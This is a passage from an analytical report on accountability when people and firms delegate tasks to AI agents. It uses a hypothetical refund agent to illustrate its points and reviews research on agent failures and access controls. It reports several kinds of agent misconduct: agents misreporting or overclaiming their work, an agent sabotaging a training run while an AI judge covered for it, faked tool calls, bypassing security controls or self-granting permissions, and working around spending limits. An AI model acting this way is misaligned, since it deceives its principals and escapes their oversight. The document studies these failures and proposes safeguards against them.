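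The sceptics also use an older idea to explain cases where no one seems responsible. In 1980 Dennis Thompson, writing about public officials, described the **problem of many hands**, which is the difficulty of saying who is responsible for an outcome when many people contributed to it. Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that the AI responsibility gap reduces to this problem and the problem of collective agency. On that view, the refund agent increases the number of contributors but raises no new moral question.

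Better records would help to find the people responsible in a case of many hands, but not in a true gap, where nobody meets the conditions for responsibility. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the current concept defective and proposes replacing it with two narrower ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". The PocketOS case looks much more like many hands than a true gap, because there were too many candidates for responsibility.

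Oimann and Tollon suggest in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* that the dispute over responsibility gaps repeats an older one about reactive attitudes, which are responses such as resentment and gratitude to how others treat us. This explains why the two sides often seem to be arguing about different things. If being responsible means deserving resentment, there is a gap whenever no one deserves resentment for a harm. But someone will nearly always be responsible if the word means being the right person to explain the harm and repair it. A board investigating wrong refunds mostly needs that person, so the sceptics, who doubt that such gaps exist, are closer to being right for its purposes.

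### Whether choosing to delegate is enough

One simple rule would make whoever delegates responsible for whatever the agent does, and AI companies already write something similar into their contracts. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) examined terms of service under which users own an agent's output and are responsible for it, however much the agent did by itself. The paper objects that these terms treat delegation as merely using a tool. It proposes recording responsibility separately for starting an action, approving a plan, carrying out a change and deploying it.

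Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, offers a better version of the rule. While a mandate is in force, it makes the principal answerable for the agent's conduct. If no principal holds a mandate, the agent's owner is responsible, meaning whoever keeps the agent running and can shut it down. Under this rule someone is always answerable, but the rule does not determine how much blame that person deserves, as three versions of the refund case show.

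Suppose a retailer tests an AI agent that handles refunds, finds that 1% of its refunds are wrong, and decides to bear the cost. When the agent makes an $80 error, the retailer can't recover the money from anyone else, but it has hardly done anything wrong. It would be more at fault if the errors fell on customers, who never agreed to a 1% chance of being wrongly refused a refund.

Suppose a retailer deploys an AI agent without testing it and gives it every customer's records because restricting its access would take an afternoon. The agent then emails one customer's order history to another. The retailer deserves a good deal of blame because anyone could have predicted this kind of mistake, even if nobody could have predicted that particular email.

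In the last case, the retailer has tested and restricted the agent carefully, but the developer changes the model without notice and the agent starts promising free replacements for life. The retailer still has to answer the customers who turn to it, but most of the blame belongs to the developer.

A principal who delegates therefore answers for the outcome, but how much blame they deserve depends on how carefully they delegated. This includes what they knew, how far the permissions exceeded the mandate, and which checks were available at what cost. Not knowing exactly what would fail is only a limited excuse. The retailer could know in advance that up to $240,000 a day was at stake, even though it could not foresee which refunds would go wrong.

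We should expect more care from principals as they supervise less. Otherwise, under this position, a company could hand its riskiest work to an agent, point to some testing, and face less blame than if its own staff had made the same mistakes. The retailer saves 20 hours of staff time a day by giving up individual approvals. It could spend two of those hours checking 120 refunds chosen at random. If 12 of the day's 1,200 refunds were wrong, it would have about a 70% chance of finding at least one. The retailer has a much weaker excuse if it spends none of the saved time on checking.

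Whoever chose to delegate is also responsible for that choice. An employee whose manager requires them to use the agent did not choose to delegate, even if the employee gives it each task.

### When agents delegate to agents

In sub-delegation, an agent passes part of its task and authority to another agent or service. A limit can be lost when the task is passed on, as Alice's budget was. Suppose the refund agent asks a second agent to write to everyone with a late parcel, but omits the instruction to leave out customers who are suing the company. The second agent does what the first asked, and the first never sees the emails.

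*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes this as a split between authority and control. The orchestrator, the agent that assigns the work, has nominal authority but sees little of the other agents' reasoning. The sub-agent controls the action but lacks the wider context. In a human organisation, the chain of command would determine who is ultimately responsible, but groups of agents have no equivalent. Responsibility is already hard to assign among the many people who designed and operate the agents, and having many agents involved makes it harder.

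An agent can also gain authority that no person explicitly granted. In an example from *Auditable Agents* (2026), Agent A delegates a task to Agent B. Agent B picks a "skill", an add-on made by a third party, and the skill calls an outside service that returns sensitive data. The log records Agent B's call, but not that Agent A started the task or that the skill was chosen during the run. The person who authorised Agent A may never have heard of the skill. The paper proposes measuring the share of actions for which an investigator can recover the whole chain. If the chain were complete for 900 of the refund agent's 1,200 daily cases, that share would be 75%, and the other 300 would have no reliable history.

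Even with complete records, a long chain of delegation is hard to supervise. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) considers it unreasonable to expect a person to audit an agent many steps away, and warns of an "accountability vacuum". It proposes "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human principal for new authority. Agents can already stop and ask, but because an agent has no assets, a company would have to cover any liability the agent accepted.

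Agents can also trigger one another's actions without anyone having planned it. In the case studies from *Agents of Chaos* (2026), people led agents to act against their nominal owners by destroying files or using up computing resources in endless loops. The study leaves open whether responsibility should lie with the owner, the user who triggered the conduct or the organisation that deployed the agents.

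Adding software to monitor other software doesn't necessarily make responsibility clearer. *Responsibility, Habit, and Control* (2026) describes how people in fields such as transport, healthcare and finance become unable to monitor autonomous systems in real time and give that work to other autonomous systems. This can produce a **responsibility cascade**, in which each decision relies on the previous one and nobody is clearly responsible for the result. Suppose a scoring system rates a fraudster as low risk. A refund agent approves a refund based on that score, a monitoring agent allows the payment based on the same score, and the manager relies on the monitoring agent. Each step is reasonable if the previous one was sound, but nobody has checked the customer directly.

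### An experiment with teams of agents

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested how safety changes when several agents share a task that one could do alone. They used five Claude models. In each comparison, every agent ran on the same model and had the same overall goals, so no agent was working against the others.

The clearest results come from a medical task. The agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had 400 patient records, and the researchers tested the program on 100 other patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of the sepsis cases. The business goal was an average cost of no more than $1,000 a patient, with treatment costing $4,000 and discharge $500. No program could meet both goals, so the experiment measured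 which one the agents would sacrifice. Catching 95% of the cases meant treating at least 27 patients, which brings the average to $1,445 even if the program treats nobody else.

In the basic team, a project manager split the work into eight modules and gave each to a different agent. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times per model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and about 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

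To find out why, the researchers had an AI model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing sick patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often than single agents, even though any of a team's nine members could have done them. Agents that noticed missed cases sometimes ignored them, explained them away or left them to another agent. The researchers call this **diffusion of responsibility**, a psychology term for bystanders each waiting for someone else to help. Across all five models, the single agent scored 24 points higher than the team. When the researchers controlled for testing, noticing and fixing, the difference shrank to 4 points, so these behaviours accounted for 84% of it.

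A second task, in which agents built a program to recommend news articles and had to balance page views against misinformation, gives much weaker support. Teams again did worse, by 12 to 17 points for four of the models but only 3 for Mythos Preview, which had the largest gap on the sepsis task. The same three behaviours explained only 16% of the difference, a share that was not statistically significant. One reason may be that teams noticed the harm in only about 7% of runs, compared with 27% on the sepsis task. Diffusion of responsibility is therefore a good explanation of the sepsis result, but not yet of unsafe teams in general. Even for sepsis, the 84% is a statistical association, because the researchers assigned team structures at random but could only observe who tested and fixed what.

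On the sepsis task, telling all eight coding agents that each was personally responsible for safety did not reliably close the gap, and neither did having them review each other's work. Making one agent the safety lead, with power to change any part of the program, raised the score by 26 points over the basic team. A written safety specification from the manager raised it by 15, and the two together raised it by 32. The specification did not lead to more testing, so it seems to have worked differently from the lead, by making each agent more cautious about its own module. In another test, agents wrote consulting proposals for clients whose aims were sometimes unethical. An independent ethics lead also helped there for the team on Opus 4.1, where the gap was clearest.

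Srinivasan and colleagues point out that staying within an assigned module can be sensible, because an agent that takes too much initiative is also dangerous. This makes such failures hard to investigate. If each agent kept to its own module, an investigator who checks them one by one may find nothing wrong, even though the program discharges patients who need treatment.

### Accountability asymmetry

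A human team with the same division of work would differ in that its members could face consequences for their actions. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, uses the term **accountability asymmetry** to describe how consequences fall on the people and institutions around an AI system, not on the system that selects the action.

Suppose a physics simulation keeps failing and someone asks an agent to fix it. The agent could loosen the required accuracy or remove the check that reveals the fault, and the run would then finish with the evidence of a real problem hidden. A scientist tempted by the same shortcut knows that it could damage a career. Engineers can retrain or restrict the agent afterwards, but concern about that does not affect its choice at the time. Even an agent that foresees that the shortcut will hide the fault may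 take it if the task rewards finishing.

One reply is that we hold the manufacturer and the airline liable for an autopilot's failures, rather than the autopilot itself, and could do the same with AI. DeBardeleben accepts much of this but says that deciding who pays after a failure does not explain what would stop the action beforehand. That slightly understates what liability can do, because a company that fears a lawsuit has a reason to restrict its agent before anything goes wrong. Employees have something to lose and agents don't, which matters most when people review only results. An employee who approves each refund could lose their job over a bad one and sees the payment before it leaves. If everyone sees only the weekly total, nobody with something to lose checks a refund before the agent sends it.

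A second AI system does not necessarily make up for this. DeBardeleben cites simulated experiments by Anthropic in which a research agent sabotaged a training run it opposed, and an AI judge that read the record declined to report the sabotage because it shared the agent's objection. Giving AI systems something to lose may not be wise either, because a system that cared about its own survival might respond to penalties but might also resist shutdown or hide its defects.

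### What the word "autonomous" leaves out

DeBardeleben objects to describing the July break-in at Hugging Face as the work of an AI system that acted autonomously or "went rogue", a common way to describe such incidents. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days, and no person directed them individually. But OpenAI had instructed the system to pursue advanced hacking techniques, reduced its tendency to refuse such work, and relied on containment that failed. In DeBardeleben's view, calling the model rogue suggests that the remedy is a better-behaved model, when people should also ask how a test gained power over another company's systems.

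*Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* treats the ethical failures of AI as failures of governance that stem from human design choices, even where opacity makes responsibility harder to assign. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci avoid basing their account on "autonomous systems" because machine autonomy is a controversial idea that tends to start debates that do not clarify who is responsible.

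Ferreira keeps the word "autonomous" but limits it to agents over which nobody holds a mandate, such as a program that improves at a game by playing against itself. A coding agent working for a developer is delegated, however long it runs without help. By this definition, the refund agent is not autonomous, and calling it so would hide the fact that the retailer authorised it.

Critics are right that the word "autonomous" can hide human decisions, but those decisions do not explain everything. OpenAI's choices gave its agents the skill and opportunity to break into Hugging Face, yet nobody had told them to do it. An account that lists only the human choices leaves out the agents' conduct, which a developer needs to understand before running such a test again. "Autonomous" is also a convenient way to say that no person approved each step, and it does little harm if writers also name the people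 who arranged things that way. If an incident report states that the agent "autonomously refunded 400 customers", the board should ask who set the $200 limit, who connected the agent to the payment system, and who decided that weekly totals were enough.

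## Which failures to expect and which go unnoticed

How much blame a principal deserves depends partly on what they could have known, so anyone who delegates to an agent should know how agents usually go wrong. The broadest evidence comes from Mittal and colleagues, who collected 163,487 posts about AI agents written in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. They found 6,623 separate descriptions of a delegation failure in 4,367 of the posts, about 2.7%.

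### What users report

The researchers read posts from each community until they had 15 that described a failure, 120 in all, and drew up categories from those. They then had a language model search larger samples for failures that fitted none of the categories. This added six categories. The final list has 23 categories in seven groups and is named MANDATE after the groups' initials. It is based on users' expectations rather than on mandates. The examples below come from the posts or from survey scenarios based on them.

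| Group | Share | Commonest categories | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Termination and resources | 29.0% | Running on without progress (15.4%), wasting resources (9.1%) | Asked to add four languages to an app, an agent used up the day's allowance without adding one |
| Adherence | 26.8% | Breaking an explicit instruction (13.0%), departing from the expected procedure (11.5%) | Told to fix two errors and touch nothing else, an agent rewrote large parts of the project |
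| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Misreporting its own actions (10.3%) | An agent said it had updated 15 files but had left one unchanged |
| Autonomy boundaries | 15.7% | Working outside the task (7.5%), taking a consequential step without asking (4.2%) | Asked for small code changes, an agent also published them to a shared repository |
| Social norms | 6.8% | Overconfidence (3.6%) | An agent kept promising that its next command would fix a connection, and none did |
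| Exposure of information | 2.5% | (single category) | An agent revealed customers' names and reservation times |
| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | (single category) | An agent judged on speed marked support tickets as resolved before customers had confirmed it |

The failures that would worry a board most are fairly rare in the posts. Agents bypassed a security control in 1.3% of the descriptions. In one scenario that would also be a security failure, an agent with read-only access to a protected file gave itself permission to change it.

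Some of the categories are opposites. Agents sometimes run too long and sometimes stop too early (4.5%), and they sometimes ask too few questions and sometimes too many (1.2%). A principal who tells an agent to ask fewer questions may therefore cause it to ask too few.

A language model, GPT-5.1, did the sorting, so the shares depend on its labels. To check them, two of the researchers labelled 95 posts without seeing the model's labels, then settled their differences. They had agreed fairly well before that, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.71, which corrects for chance agreement. Averaged across the categories, 95% of the model's labels were right, but it found only 66% of the failures that the humans found. Even 66% is probably too high for the whole collection, because the model had already tagged 70 of the 95 posts and only 25 were drawn at random. Most of the 6,623 descriptions are therefore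 genuine, but the posts must contain many more.

Over the 18 months, adherence failures fell from 31.4% of the descriptions to 20.7%, while termination and resource failures rose by about 0.6 percentage points a month. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models got better at following instructions and that people then gave them larger tasks, which left more room for waste.

Instruction-following looks worse in records of real coding sessions. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) searched 20,574 sessions for moments when a developer objected to what an agent had done, and found 16,118 such episodes. In 38% of them the agent had violated the developer's explicit constraints, and in 23% it had reported its own work inaccurately. Both shares rose between February 2025 and April 2026.

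The two studies can both be right. Episodes per user message fell in the coding sessions, so constraint violations could make up a larger share of episodes while becoming rarer. Tang and colleagues also had no separate category for agents that kept running without making progress, which was the largest category in the Reddit posts. Still, the Reddit trend does not show that agents now follow instructions reliably.

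In about 90% of the episodes in the coding sessions, the developer lost only effort and trust, and only 11 episodes caused hard-to-reverse damage to a system. However, developers were there to object. Where the conversation showed how a problem ended, the agent had corrected itself without prompting in only 3% of cases. That figure is probably too low for agents in general, since the researchers counted only episodes in which a developer objected, but it gives little reason to expect an unattended agent to catch its own mistakes.

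### What experienced users think they would notice

Reddit posts cannot show how common each failure is, because people tend to post about whatever annoyed or surprised them. So in July and August 2026 Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 people who used agents often. Each participant read a description and a short scenario for five of the 23 categories and said whether they had experienced each failure. They then rated, from 1 to 5, how serious it was, how easy it was to notice, and how willing they would be to delegate again.

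Before seeing any scenarios, participants described a time when an agent had let them down. Only 36 of the 73 described a specific delegation failure, and their accounts covered 14 categories. After reading the scenarios, participants collectively reported having experienced all 23.

How often people recalled a category unprompted had almost no relation to how many had experienced it (rank correlation −0.06). Of the 16 people who rated excessive flattery and apology, 13 had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted. The Reddit posts were no better a guide to experience (correlation 0.03). A manager who asks staff whether anything has gone wrong with the refund agent will therefore get a poor picture of its failures. Describing particular failures and asking about each would be better.

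People generally judged the more serious failures to be harder to notice, with a correlation of −0.61 between seriousness and ease of noticing. They rated bypassing a security control 4.24 for seriousness and exposing information 4.14, compared with 1.93 for asking for confirmation too often. They also considered taking consequential steps without asking, giving sub-agents too much authority and misreporting actions to be both serious and hard to notice.

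Part of this correlation may come from who did the rating. People who had experienced a failure rated it about 0.6 points less serious and about 0.5 points easier to notice than people who only found it plausible. Only 5 of the 17 people who rated bypassed security controls had experienced that failure, which probably made its ratings more serious and harder to notice than if more of them had.

People who had experienced a failure were also about 0.9 points more willing to delegate again, perhaps because they had learned that they could cope with it. But the survey recruited people who still used agents frequently, so it missed anyone whom a bad failure had put off. People who didn't notice a failure, such as an agent bypassing a control, would also report that it had never happened. Only 1 of 14 raters had experienced an exposure of information, which may mean that exposures are rare or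 that people rarely discover them.

People most often mentioned changing the agent's instructions, which made up 36% of the longer-term remedies. They tended to suggest changing permissions for autonomy failures and checking the work themselves for misrepresentation. Changing instructions takes little effort and makes sense if the agent did not know about a limit, but it is less promising if the agent knew the limit and disregarded it. Agents breaking instructions was the second-largest category in the Reddit posts, and PocketOS already had a written rule against destructive git commands when the agent deleted the PocketOS database.

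The survey is too small to give failure rates. With 14 to 17 raters per category, one person's answer changes the share who have experienced a failure by about six or seven percentage points. The participants and the Reddit communities also lean towards software development, so they provide little evidence about refunds. The ratings measure perceptions, which can differ from a failure's actual consequences. One participant threw away an agent's changes and redid the work by hand, yet rated the failure only slightly serious.

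Researchers have often neglected the failures users encounter most. Mittal and colleagues looked for papers, benchmarks, workshops and other signs of active research, and only 20 of the 214 they found concerned agents acting for a user. Eleven of 17 raters had experienced an agent that kept running without making progress, but Mittal's team found only three papers on preventing this, none of them about agents working for a user. By contrast, exposure of information has its own workshop and conference track.

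### How much people actually notice

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested what people notice instead of asking them. They asked 36 people to each do six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code was wrong but passed the automatic checks. Participants found and fixed the fault in only 28 of 71 cases (39%), although the instructions had warned them that the checks covered only basic functions. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

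People who often delegated work to agents caught no more faults than people who seldom did. This is a reason to doubt the experienced users in the survey, who thought failures were easier to notice. Skill at the work did help. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the faults and the six beginners fixed 17%, though these groups were small. A retailer choosing someone to check refunds should therefore prefer an employee who knows the refund policy well to one who is just used to working with AI.

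Participants who caught a fault had spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, versus 5.8 minutes for those who missed it. Having just seen a task visibly fail its checks may also have helped, but only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after such a task, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The samples are small, but they suggest that a reviewer who finds one bad refund may soon go back to skimming.

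A better display of the agent's work may not solve this. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes earlier user studies in which an interface designed to help people find errors raised their confidence more than their accuracy.

### Delegation regret

*Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) examines "delegation regret", in which people like the result but object to the agent's overstepping. Twenty computer science students used OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer and can read files, send email and run commands. After each of five tasks, the students rated the agent on several scales from 1 to 5.

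| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Draft and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students remarked that OpenClaw had sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted to see a preview. The assignment check had higher stakes but caused no such reaction, probably because the agent only said which file to submit and left the student to submit it. Pochampally and colleagues conclude that people object most when an action cannot be undone and other people will see it. They concede that the two tasks differed in other ways, so the experiment cannot isolate the cause.

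The email is a weaker example of unauthorised action than it first appears, because the task was to draft and send it, and one student admitted telling the agent to do so. Sending it was within the mandate unless the agent was implicitly required to show the draft first. The email task also had the lowest success score, so some of the discomfort may have been about quality.

In the schedule task, OpenClaw saved a file to the student's folder without mentioning it. 8 of the 20 students said this surprised them, although they generally thought the schedule was good. The other 12 may not have minded, or may not have seen the file.

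All the students did the tasks in the same order, with one agent that did not offer previews, so the scores may not carry over to other products. They also knew that the documents were invented and that the email went to a test account. The researchers expect stronger reactions when the professor is real.

### Why an agent's own report is weak evidence

A principal who wasn't watching often has only the agent's account of what it did. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested such accounts in 1,140 runs across 12 models. They asked agents to review sets of files, for example in a security audit, and to describe how they had scoped the review. The files fit within each model's context window, and the researchers counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line unique to it.

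Even by that lenient measure, agents left at least one file unread in 68% of the runs. The report was misleading in 80% of those incomplete runs. In about half of the incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed to have reviewed everything, and in roughly another quarter, it did not mention the gap. The share of incomplete runs with misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for one version of GPT-5.6.

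The false claims also hid defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of these defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. When the researchers required agents to pass parts of the review to sub-agents, the agents covered more files, but for every model tested, at least 83% of the reports on incomplete reviews were still misleading. The researchers designed the tasks to demand thoroughness, so an agent doing simpler work would probably misreport less often.

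Reports from ordinary work are also unreliable. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real coding sessions against the session records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong after users challenged them, 69% overstated what the agent had achieved.

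Many of these reports described real work. One agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded its changes to the wrong repository. Another reported that a new version of a service was "deployed and healthy" when the health check had run on the old version. A reviewer who asked either agent for evidence would have received a genuine test result that did not support the claim.

An agent's report is more believable when it admits a problem than when it claims success. *AgentSWE* (2026) tested coding agents on building other agents. Nine final reports conflicted with the record, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with the record. This may be because training rewards agents for appearing to finish, an explanation that Smyth and colleagues suggest but did not test. If the refund agent reports that it could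 not settle 40 cases, the retailer can probably believe it, but someone needs to check a report that it settled all 1,200 correctly.

### Where a reviewer should look

Some failures show in the result, in the agent's messages, or in its running costs. The retailer will see that cases are still open, that the agent keeps asking for confirmation, or that the computing bill has doubled. It will also hear from customers who did not get their money, though perhaps not from those who got too much.

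Other failures can leave the result looking normal. The agent might open the records of people who never asked for a refund, skip a required check before paying, or give a second agent access to the whole customer database. Every customer could still receive the right amount, so only a record of the agent's actions would reveal the failure. If the agent handled cases from 1,200 customers but the access log shows that it opened 1,900 customers' records, the reviewer should ask why it opened the other 700.

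The reviewer also has to know what should have happened. A log entry for an $80 payment does not show that the policy required the customer to return the goods first. To find out whether the payment broke the policy, the reviewer has to compare it with the policy and the returns record.

The best records come from systems the agent cannot edit. In one survey scenario from Mittal and colleagues, a company changed the keys to its payment system and an agent's refund requests began to fail. The agent started writing refunds directly into the company's database, which then showed refunds that no customer had received. A reviewer who compared the database with the payment provider's records would have found the missing payments on the first day.

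The transcript of an agent's run is better evidence than its final report, but an agent may be able to tamper with the transcript too. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into the July break-in at Hugging Face. METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts.

Software can do much of the work of comparing 1,200 cases a day with the logs, which nobody could do by hand. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that breaks a report into separate claims and checks each against the record. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model found only 60% when simply asked whether it could find any. The detector misses about one unfaithful claim in eight, so a person should check the claims that matter most. For the refund agent, those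 include any claim that it has paid a customer, because the retailer may close the case based on that claim.

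## Setting the limits of an agent's authority before it starts

A principal can prevent some failures by deciding carefully what authority to grant an agent before it starts. The grant consists of a written mandate and matching permissions in the payment system, the database and the email account. If the permissions are too wide, the agent can exceed its mandate. If the principal sets permissions but doesn't write down the mandate, an investigator will later have to piece it together from old emails.

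### What a grant contains

The retailer could write the following grant for its refund agent. The figures are invented, and a real grant would also name the people who answer for the agent.

| Term | What the retailer decides | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Settle refund requests under the refund policy | People who review a sample of cases |
| Actions | Look up orders, pay refunds, email the customer concerned; promise nothing beyond the refund | The list of connected tools; for promises, an instruction and sampled review |
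| Money | $200 a refund, the purchase price per order, $60,000 a day in total | The payment system |
| Data | Records of customers with an open case; email only to the address on the order | The database and the mail server |
| Duration | 90 days | An expiry date in the agent's credential |
| Asking a person | Before refunds that meet a trigger | The payment system, which holds the payment |
| Sub-delegation | A translation service may receive the text of a message, and nothing else | A separate, narrower credential |
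| Evidence | Order number, policy clause, returns record and version of the grant | The payment system, which refuses a refund without them |

Where the other terms do not mention a case, the agent's authority depends on its stated purpose, so the purpose has to be narrow enough to rule out some actions. "Handle customer complaints" could cover a promise of free replacements for life, which would be excluded if the purpose were "Settle refund requests under the refund policy."

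An agent can often achieve the same purpose with more or less authority. To find out whether a customer returned a lamp, the refund agent could look up one order number or download the whole returns database. Only the second plan needs permission to download the database, so the task itself doesn't require it. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, therefore argue that limiting authority begins with the choice of plan. The agent should first look for a good enough plan π with A(π) ⊆ G, which means that all the permissions the plan needs, A(π), are among those already granted, G. It should ask for more permissions only if it finds no such plan.

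A list of allowed actions is safer than a list of forbidden ones because nobody can think of everything an agent might do, as the gap in PocketOS's rules showed. Forbidden actions are still worth listing when an allowed tool could perform them, such as making a promise by email.

If refunds average $40, a normal day costs $48,000. A daily limit of $60,000 leaves some room above that and cuts the worst case of $240,000 by three quarters. Limits on data should cover where the agent may send it as well as what the agent may read. Zhou and Zhang stress that access to a document does not include authority to send it to someone.

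How long a permission should last depends on what the agent could do with it. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework that Google DeepMind published in February 2026, would allow standing permissions for routine, reversible work. For high-stakes work, it would grant permission only when a task requires it and end that permission when the task ends. The refund agent could hold a 90-day permission to look up orders but receive separate permission to pay each refund. Any permission should also lapse if the agent changes substantially, and the retailer needs a way to end it early.

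Ordinary logs record who did what, to what, and when. *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, another draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation by Bucci, Caballero and colleagues, adds that once authority passes between parties, the log must also record who delegated which permission to whom. The log should also record the version of the grant, because the retailer may change its policy in March and receive a complaint in May about a refund from February.

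### Why an instruction is weaker than an enforced limit

A limit written as an instruction works only if the model interprets it correctly, keeps track of it through a long task and acts on it. The model may read "sensitive data" differently from the person who wrote it, follow a contrary instruction in a fraudster's email, or leave the limit out when it passes the task on. If the payment system itself blocks refunds above $200, that limit holds whatever the model has read or concluded.

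*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) concludes that instructions in everyday language are too unreliable to be the only control. It distinguishes task scoping, which limits the jobs an agent may do, from resource scoping, which limits the files, tools and accounts it may use. Ordinary software can enforce resource limits exactly. If an agent has read-only access to a folder, a deceptive email cannot get it to write there. Task limits are harder to express as rules when the task is open-ended.

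South and colleagues therefore propose combining plain-language instructions with formal access rules. A user writes, for example, that the agent may read and write the folders about one project but may not open the financial folders. A language model turns this into a formal access rule, the user checks and corrects the rule, and ordinary software enforces it. The user's check is the weak point, because someone who could not have written the rule may not notice that it leaves out a folder. They leave the reliability of the translation to future work.

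A limit can also get lost after someone has written it correctly. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send one summary to one partner. The policy records both restrictions, but the credential made from it grants only a general permission to send mail. The mail server checks the credential, finds it valid and would deliver anything to anyone. Zhou and Zhang state the condition that such a system breaks:

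effects the controls allow ⊆ effects the policy permits

The condition covers everything the agent could do, so a month without a misdirected email does not show that it holds. Software can check the condition only if the policy and every effect of the tools are written in a simple formal language and the agent cannot bypass the controls. A retailer that cannot meet those requirements can still test the forbidden cases itself before launch, such as by attempting a refund of $201 or an email to an address that is not on the order.

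Agents also look for another route when a control blocks them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that designers intend agents to do this and that it often helps, as when an agent finishes a task without using sensitive information. The workaround becomes overreach if the control is there because someone objects to the action itself. An agent that cannot refund $250 might refund $125 twice, which is why the table has a limit per order. The retailer should also give the agent the limits as instructions and explain the reasons for them, including that it objects to the total refunded and not to the size of one payment.

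Some controls keep secrets away from the agent. Bucci and colleagues doubt that a language model can be trusted with a password, because someone may talk the model into revealing it. Their editor, Alan Karp, proposes an "agent policy enforcer", a program without AI that holds the secrets, makes requests on the agent's behalf and can block dangerous ones. If PocketOS had kept its token in such a program, the agent could not have read it.

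### Delegating what someone can check

The central rule of *Intelligent AI Delegation* is "contract-first decomposition". Whoever delegates a task must first decide how they will verify the result. If the result would be too subjective, expensive or complex to verify, they keep splitting the task until each part can be verified with an available check.

The retailer can verify only parts of the instruction "deal with this complaint properly". Separate records show whether the customer complained within 30 days of delivery, whether the goods came back, and whether the refund equals the price paid. Deciding whether the product description was misleading still takes judgement, and the framework would let the retailer assign that part to a person.

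The framework lists four ways to verify a result. The principal can inspect it directly or pay a trusted third party to inspect it. The agent can supply a cryptographic proof that a given program ran correctly on given data, which the principal can check without seeing the data. Several agents can also judge the result, and those who agree with the majority receive a reward. Direct inspection suits most refunds. A cryptographic proof could show that the agent applied the refund rules correctly, but not that the customer was telling the truth.

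Before any work begins, the parties would agree on what counts as proof of completion, such as a test log signed by a separate testing agent. The framework sketches an extra field to specify this in A2A, a protocol agents use to exchange tasks. An agent that cannot produce the proof would have to decline the task.

The framework would also let agents earn authority. New agents would face payment caps and compulsory oversight, while agents with a good record would have higher caps and less oversight. One weakness noted in the framework is that an agent could build a good record by accepting only easy tasks. For example, a thousand correct $20 refunds would be weak evidence that the retailer could trust the agent with $500.

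When a task is split, parts that each pass their check can still add up to a bad result. In the sepsis experiment by Srinivasan and colleagues, agents that kept to their own modules produced a program that missed sick patients. The retailer should therefore also follow some cases from the first email to the final payment. Negotiating and verifying take effort, so the framework would exempt short, routine, low-stakes tasks for which the overhead would exceed the value.

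*Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes a design and reports no experiments. Its review of existing protocols finds gaps in them. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, gives a caller full use of a tool and has no built-in way to limit the caller to read-only access. AP2, a payment protocol for agents, lets a principal sign a spending limit but does not check that the work was done.

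### Credentials that name a person, a scope and an end date

People often delegate online by sharing a password. Bucci and colleagues call this impersonation and compare it to telling a friend your personal entry code for a nightclub. You cannot withdraw the friend's access without changing your own code, and the club cannot tell which of you came in. In a real delegation, the principal can withdraw the agent's access separately, and the log shows which of them acted.

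South and colleagues would achieve this by extending OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols behind the familiar screen on which a user lets a calendar application read their airline bookings. Their scheme has three digital tokens:

- **A user token** identifies the person, as in an ordinary login.
- **An agent token** identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limits.
- **A delegation token** refers to the other two and states what the agent may do, until when, and how a service can find out whether the person has withdrawn it.

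The user logs in with an identity provider, registers the agent there and signs the delegation token. When the agent contacts a service, the service checks the token's signature, scope and expiry date before allowing any action. A booking site could then hold the payment card and enforce a spending limit, so the user would not have to give the agent the card number and rely on it to stay within budget.

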